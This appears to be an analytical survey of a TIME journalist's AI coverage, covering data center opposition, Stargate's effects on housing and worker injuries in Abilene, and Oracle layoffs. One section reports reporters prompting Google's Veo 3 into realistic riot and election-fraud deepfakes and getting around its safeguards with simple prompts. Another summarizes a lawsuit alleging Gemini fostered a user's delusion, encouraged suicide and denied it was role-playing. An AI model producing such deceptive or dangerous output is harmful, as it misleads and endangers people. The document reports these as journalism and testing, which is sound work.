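TIME's newsletter *In the Loop* calls the 2023 cover story "prescient" about corporate pressure on AI. The same two reporters write the newsletter, so this is self-praise, but it is mostly deserved. They saw early that competition would lead companies to set caution aside, even when their leaders took the dangers seriously. They did not foresee that those leaders would later ask publicly for a slower pace.

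### Chow's coverage of AI companies in 2024

Chow returned to the subject alone in May 2024 with a story about Scarlett Johansson's dispute with OpenAI. He presented the dispute as another case of OpenAI and Altman asking for forgiveness rather than permission, applying the cover story's criticism of haste to a single company.

That December he reviewed the whole year in an article that TIME's *Artificial Intelligence* page credits to him alone. In the print version, *Going All In*, Chow (2024) judged that technology's biggest impact in 2024 may have been on the global economy. Nvidia's share price had nearly tripled. He now used "arms race" for the construction of data centers and factories, where in 2023 it had meant the release of chatbots.

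The review, which TIME (2024) also published online, gives more space to AI's harms than to its benefits. It covers Google DeepMind's silver-medal result in a mathematics competition, better hurricane forecasts and growing fleets of driverless cars. The harms it describes include AI systems that picked out bombing targets in Ukraine and Gaza, and Russian deepfakes aimed at American voters. Chow also noted that Musk was warning the public about AI's threat to human existence while racing to build a chatbot more powerful than ChatGPT.

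Chow's judgment that the grand visions for AI were "still far into the future" now looks too cautious. A year later, his editor in chief could cite an AI that had solved a mathematical problem open for 30 years.

### Testing Google's video generator

In 2025 Chow and Perrigo tested Veo 3, Google's new tool for making video from written descriptions. A copy of the resulting article in the AI Incident Database has no byline, but The Week's *Unreal* credits it to both of them. There is no record of who wrote the prompts.

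For *Google's Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (TIME, 2025), Chow and Perrigo described inflammatory scenes to Veo 3 to see which ones it would produce. It made realistic clips of a Pakistani crowd burning a Hindu temple and of an election worker shredding ballots. Another prompt was based on a real event in Liverpool, where a car had driven into a crowd and the police had quickly said that the driver was white, to head off racist rumors. Veo 3 produced a similar scene with a Black driver.

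Some of Google's safeguards worked. Veo 3 would not generate video of a fictional hurricane and generally would not depict famous people such as Trump. In a technical paper, Google had played down the risk of misinformation, partly because the tool's videos tended to look like cinema. The two reporters got around that cinematic look with simple prompts.

The test shows that such clips were easy to make, but not that they would fool many people or cause violence. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. After TIME contacted Google, the company said it would add a visible watermark to Veo 3's videos, though the mark was small enough to crop out.

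### The Architects of AI

TIME chose "The Architects of AI" as its 2025 Person of the Year. Charlie Campbell, Chow and Perrigo share the byline on the main feature, published on December 11, and five more people are credited with reporting. The feature doesn't identify who did which parts. Campbell covers AI from Asia, so the passages on China are probably Campbell's. Chow may have reported the scene at the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, since he published a story about that city's housing two months later.

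As editor in chief, Sam Jacobs defended the choice in a letter published by TIME (2025), writing that nobody had had a greater impact that year than the people who "imagined, designed, and built AI". He also warned that power was concentrated in a few business leaders to a degree not seen since the Gilded Age, the late 19th-century period of industrial fortunes. Chow and Perrigo had raised the same worry in 2023, when they wrote that AI could make its owners powerful enough to rival states.

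Improve the News, a news digest, carried the objection that TIME had celebrated chief executives instead of the engineers and researchers who did the work. This is a reasonable criticism of the title and the choice of subjects, but it is less fair to the article, which also covers a bereaved family, a lonely man in Indiana who talks to chatbots, and students who fear that AI is making their classmates less creative.

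Campbell, Chow and Perrigo mainly argued that in 2025 the debate about using AI responsibly "gave way to a sprint to deploy it". They wrote that warnings of human extinction had mostly quieted and that cautious people were no longer in charge. Their account described 2025 well, and Huang and Son gave them plenty of material for it, but it held as a guide to what came next only until Amodei's essay nine months later.

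TIME had money at stake in AI, as it had in cryptocurrency, and the feature discloses this. OpenAI has a licensing and technology agreement with TIME, and Amazon licenses the magazine's content. TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, an investor in Anthropic.

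## Reporting on data centers, workers and public opposition to AI

Two months after naming the Architects of AI its Person of the Year, TIME put their opponents on the cover. *The People vs. AI* (2026) appeared online on February 19 under Chow's name, with reporting by Harry Booth, and the March 9 print edition credits them jointly. The article opens in a church in Richmond, Virginia, where nearly 200 Republicans and Democrats had gathered before going to the state capitol to testify against data centers.

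### The People vs. AI

Chow and Booth profiled nine people who wanted to stop AI or at least slow it down:

| Person | Occupation | What they had done by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Francesca Hong | Wisconsin legislator running for governor | Co-drafted a bill to pause data center construction statewide |
| Michael Grayston | Pastor in Austin, Texas | Held church forums on AI and its emotional and social costs |
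| Alicia Johnson | Georgia utility regulator | Won her seat partly by promising to make data centers pay their own way |
| Justine Bateman | Filmmaker | Founded a festival for films made without AI |
| John Palowitch | Former Google researcher | Left Google and helped organize protests over its government contracts |
| Jordan Harmon and Mackenzie Roberts | Activists in Oklahoma | Campaigned against a data center on Muscogee Nation land, which the tribe's council then rejected |
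| Joe Allen | Writer, formerly on Steve Bannon's *War Room* show | Lobbied against a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws |
| Hannah Drummond | Nurse in North Carolina | Helped nurses at 17 facilities win a say in how hospitals introduce new technology |

The article supports these portraits with data. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that five times as many Americans were concerned about AI's growing use in daily life as were excited about it. Data Center Watch, a research group that follows local opposition, calculated that activists had stalled $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. Some of those projects may still go ahead.

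In a letter that TIME published with the cover, Sam Jacobs described Chow's main finding as that anxiety about AI unites people who might struggle to agree on anything else. The nine profiles can't prove this, because Chow and Booth chose people who were already critics. The spread of opposition across the country is better evidence. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in June that more than 800 groups in 49 states were fighting about 1,500 planned data centers. In OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026), Amanda Litman, who recruits Democratic candidates for state and local office, said she was hearing the same worry in red, blue and purple states.

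Spotlight PA found that what looked like a movement was a series of separate local fights over different grievances. The people on TIME's list also had different aims. Hong wanted a moratorium, while Johnson wanted data centers to use clean energy and cut their consumption when demand peaks. Drummond and Grayston accepted some uses of AI. They agreed that AI was moving too fast, which is enough for a coalition to block a data center but probably not to write a law.

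### The housing shortage in Abilene

Stargate is a $500 billion data center program that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced with President Trump in January 2025. Its first site is just outside Abilene, a West Texas city of a little over 100,000 people. The developer, Crusoe, hired thousands of construction workers from out of state who needed housing.

Chow (2026) reported in *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City* that the average monthly rent there had reached $2,395, according to Zillow, up $1,000, or about 72%, in a year. Motels and RV parks filled up. A bail bondsman told Chow that police had arrested a Stargate employee for trespassing while he slept in his truck.

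People with housing vouchers, which help low-income tenants pay rent, had the most trouble. A voucher in Abilene generally expires after 90 days if the holder can't find a landlord. Gene Reed, who runs the city's housing authority, said it used to place 80% of its clients in that time and now placed about 50%.

Chow relied on Zillow's figures, the project's tax agreements, and interviews with people who work with poor and homeless residents. These sources are good evidence that Stargate made the shortage worse, but they don't show by how much. Reed said the city lacked about 5,600 homes before the data center. A resident who blamed Stargate told KTTZ (2026), a Texas public radio station, that three universities and an Air Force base had already strained the market. The director of the local Habitat for Humanity, who had seen whole families arrive at homeless encampments for the first time,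 told Chow he had "to assume" there was a connection to Stargate. Zillow's average also depends on which homes are listed, so it may overstate the increase for a typical tenant.

City leaders defended the project, pointing to 2025 sales tax revenue that was 40% above the average of the previous four years. Mayor Weldon Hurt said the project had brought thousands of jobs and that the city had approved 1,000 new homes. Crusoe called itself a long-term partner of the community, and Oracle said it was developing training for residents. Abilene's development corporation predicted more than $22 million a year in tax revenue for 20 years. The city needs $110 million of street repairs and had budgeted $7 million for them.

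That forecast already accounts for property tax breaks, most of them 85%. In return, the project must invest at least $3 billion and employ over 400 people at $57,600 a year. If the companies would otherwise have gone elsewhere, as council member Brian Yates argued, the city gained the remaining 15% of the tax, but if they would have come anyway, it gave up 85% that it could have collected. Chow cited the economist Timothy Bartik, who thinks the industry vastly overstates the fiscal benefits. Abilene had open land, wind and solar power, which suggests that its officials had some room to bargain.

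### Injuries at Stargate

Chow returned to Abilene for an investigation that TIME published on June 25. The main records behind *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026) were filings from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), two lawsuits, police records and logs of 911 calls. Chow also interviewed three workers, including two electricians who had signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) and spoke anonymously.

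The OSHA files describe three accidents in 2025 that broke workers' legs:

- In May an excavator pinned a worker, breaking both femurs, his pelvis and an ankle. OSHA faulted DPR Construction, a lead contractor, for poor training and fined it $5,674. DPR contested the citation and blamed the employee, and OSHA withdrew it in a settlement.
- A week later, glass panels weighing 1,400 pounds fell on another worker's leg. The subcontractor told OSHA that its employees had been "in a rush". It then trained them to unpack glass safely, and OSHA closed the case.
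- In July a jack slipped and a pipe knocked a worker off a ladder. OSHA found the equipment unsuitable and fined a subcontractor $21,000, which it later cut to $13,000.

The sheriff's office had logged 14 emergency calls from the first Stargate site since December 2024. At least one was for an apparent heart attack rather than an accident. Some injuries are also missing from the logs, including the one alleged by Angelica Hernandez, a concrete driver who is suing DPR for more than $250,000. She says a cement chute struck her in October 2025. DPR denies her allegations. The other plaintiff, truck driver Daniel Gonzalez, says a worker threw down a chain that hit him on the head in March 2026. He is suing the contractors Kiewit and MMR, which declined to discuss the case. Gonzalez has since returned to the site and says safety there has improved.

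The electricians complained that handwashing stations lacked soap and water, and that managers called cold drinking water a luxury in the Texas summer. One blamed the race to catch up with Google. His account fits Chow and Perrigo's 2023 argument that competition makes companies careless, although construction sites were dangerous long before AI.

Oracle replied that the site was "far safer than most" and recorded incidents at a rate about 2.5 times lower than the industry norm. Oracle says some 8,000 people have worked 20 million hours at the first campus, which equals 10,000 people working full-time for a year. If construction normally produced, say, 2.5 recorded injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, an average project of this size would have 250, and one as safe as Oracle describes would have 100. The handful of cases Chow documented can't refute Oracle's claim, because they are consistent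 with either total.

Chow's main objection was that employers keep these logs themselves. He cited a 2004 study in which researchers estimated that employers omitted 33% to 69% of job-related injuries and illnesses from such logs. But that flaw affects the industry average too. Even if Stargate's logs missed 69% of cases and everyone else's missed only 33%, Stargate would still be slightly safer than the norm by Oracle's ratio. The better reason to doubt Oracle's figure is that the company declined to share the data behind it. DPR and Crusoe cited the same figure and did not respond when Chow asked them to support it.

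The investigation therefore documents particular failures better than the site's overall record. It also shows that outsiders can't easily judge that record because workers are bound by NDAs and responsibility is spread over many subcontractors.

### A chatbot lawsuit, Oracle's layoffs and the MAGA letter

Chow has also written about people allegedly harmed by AI companies' products or spending. On March 4 he reported on a lawsuit against Google over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who killed himself in October 2025. Gavalas's father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini drew him into a delusion, sent him on armed "missions" and encouraged his suicide. In *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*, Chow (2026) writes that, according to the complaint, Gavalas's messages set off 38 internal warnings but Google never restricted his account.

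Google called the conversations a long fantasy role play and said Gemini had identified itself as AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. According to the complaint, the chatbot answered no when he asked whether this was role play. Chow included facts that complicate the family's case, including a difficult divorce and an earlier domestic violence charge. But most of the chat excerpts he quoted come from the complaint, and the plaintiff's lawyers chose them. A court would need the full logs to judge what caused the death.

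Chow wrote about Oracle again on May 1, in a story about its layoffs of up to 30,000 people, nearly a fifth of its workforce. He interviewed eight former employees, some of whom said Oracle had asked them to train the AI systems that would replace them. More than 600 workers signed a letter asking for better severance, and Oracle said it would deal with them only individually. It declined to comment to Chow. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Oracle had not said how many people it cut, and people disagree about whether such layoffs come from automation or from the need to pay for AI hardware.

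Chow's reporting suggests that Oracle cut jobs because it needed money, rather than because AI could replace the workers. Analysts at TD Cowen had estimated that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs would free $8 billion to $10 billion for data centers. Several of the workers said that Oracle's AI tools produced poor code or wasted their time, which makes it doubtful that the tools could already do their jobs.

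Later in May, more than 60 figures in MAGA, Trump's political movement, asked him in a letter to require government testing and approval of powerful AI models before release. Humans First, the group that organized the letter, was being launched with Joe Allen's help when he appeared in TIME's February cover story. In *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?*, whose opening the Institute for Family Studies (2026) reprinted, Chow wrote that this wing of the movement threatened to overtake the White House's allies in the technology industry.

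Axios' *Scoop* (2026), however, reported that the prevailing view in the White House still favored light regulation. Within days, technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI, according to Fortune (2026). Chow's claim about Republican voters had stronger support. Fortune cited a poll in which 79% of them favored government safety testing before release. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for AI regulation, and one of its staff signed the letter, as The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* noted. Still, the wording of the question alone is unlikely to explain so wide a margin.

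### Henrico County's housing fund

The strongest case for data centers in Chow's work is his March TIME article about Henrico County, near Richmond, *How a Virginia County Turned Data Center Cash into Housing*. In 2024 the county set up a $60 million housing fund with data center tax revenue. Axios explained in *Henrico's $60M plan to transform affordable housing* (2024) that buyers own the house while a trust keeps the land, and that the county waives some building fees. The county expected prices up to 30% below the market.

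The fund had helped finance 119 homes by September, according to Richmond Magazine. WKAR (2026) reported in January that more than 380 had been "awarded", which may include some that builders haven't finished. Prices ranged from $185,000 for a two-bedroom condo to $350,000 for a four-bedroom house. One buyer, a single mother studying for a nursing degree, told the Henrico Citizen she had thought she would never own a home.

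Henrico got this money partly by changing its tax rate on data center property. In 2017 the county cut the rate from $3.50 to 40 cents per $100 of assessed value to attract the industry, and it later raised the rate to $2.60, according to The Richmonder's *Henrico became a data center hub seemingly overnight*. The county has also limited further data centers since it founded the trust, but WKAR reported that the limits had not stopped the money from coming in.

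The example weakens the claim that data centers bring a community nothing, but a similar fund would not have solved Abilene's problem. Henrico's fund is for first-time buyers who earn 60% to 120% of the area's median income, about $61,000 to $123,000 for a family of three. Abilene's voucher holders are much poorer and need to rent now, while the construction workers are in town.

Virginia's legislative research commission, JLARC, concluded that data centers benefit the state's economy, mostly while companies are building them. Industry representatives told the commission that a typical 250,000-square-foot center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them on contract. In Abilene, the construction boom increased both sales tax receipts and rents, and both effects may fade when the builders leave. Property tax revenue should last longer, so the size of the tax break matters more than the number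 of jobs.

### Foreign money and concentrated power

Some of the industry's allies say the opposition isn't really local. Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator who co-chairs the AI Infrastructure Coalition, told Chow in June that a "foreign influence campaign" was trying to weaken America's lead in AI. The Spectator reported that a conservative group had made a similar claim about foreign funding, and that another, Power the Future, had written to two members of Congress.

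Sinema offered no evidence for her claim in the statement that Chow quoted, and The Spectator itself attributed the backlash to electricity prices, water, fear for jobs and distrust of large technology companies. In a May Gallup poll, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center in their area. Foreign donors are unlikely to have created opposition that widespread, though they might amplify it. A foreign rival would gain from slower American construction, and outside money could help small groups hire staff and coordinate.

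In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, who share many of the activists' worries, argue that a focus on data centers can hide a larger problem, the power that AI gives to a few companies and their owners. A town can defeat a data center without changing who controls the technology, and the company may build in the next county.

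The criticism applies to much of Chow's 2026 work, but not all of it. Palowitch, the former Google researcher, told TIME that he feared people would become too dependent on AI tools to break away from the monopolies behind them. There is also a practical reason to start with data centers, which are one of the few parts of the industry that residents can vote on. Trump signed an order in December 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, as Sanders and Schneier themselves note, but local governments still decide on zoning and tax breaks.

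### Data centers as an election issue

On June 19 TIME published Chow's *The Growing Political Power of Anti-Data Center Activists*. Seattle, Holyoke in Massachusetts and Monterey Park in California had passed data center bans that month. Arizona had adopted a three-year moratorium on data center tax breaks, despite lobbying led by Sinema. Voters in Festus, Missouri, had removed half their city council after it approved a $6 billion project. Chow argued that activists were using the threat of elections to win concessions. He also reported that activists lost in El Paso, where the council voted 5–3 to keep its deal with Meta after more than eight hours of public comments.

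Festus is the clearest of these cases, because voters there punished the council for one project. Georgia, which the February cover described, is harder to interpret. Johnson and another Democrat, Peter Hubbard, won seats on the state's utility commission in November 2025, after years without a Democrat on it. Data centers were a large issue in that race, but the commission had also approved six rate increases from 2023 to 2025, and many voters thought the increases and the data centers were related.

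The February cover had gone further and suggested that AI could be a pivotal factor in the 2026 midterms. AI was already a campaign issue. Hong had made limits on data centers a key promise, and in August one of her supporters told OPB that no other candidate was standing up against the centers. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told TIME that politicians who sided with large technology companies against workers would suffer serious political damage. But he also runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group critical of the industry, so he had an interest in saying this.

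Chow's June examples came from cities and one state budget, so they support his claim about activists' local power better than the broader suggestion on the cover about the midterms. A dispute over a single data center can decide a town council election, but voters choosing a senator also have to weigh the economy, the president and other issues that divide the parties.

In 2024 Chow reported on the cryptocurrency industry's success in winning over candidates. In June 2026 he wrote that the AI industry's campaign spending had so far been less effective because so many kinds of people disliked data centers. Arizona fits that explanation. The industry had kept more of its influence in Washington, as Trump's retreat from the executive order in May showed.
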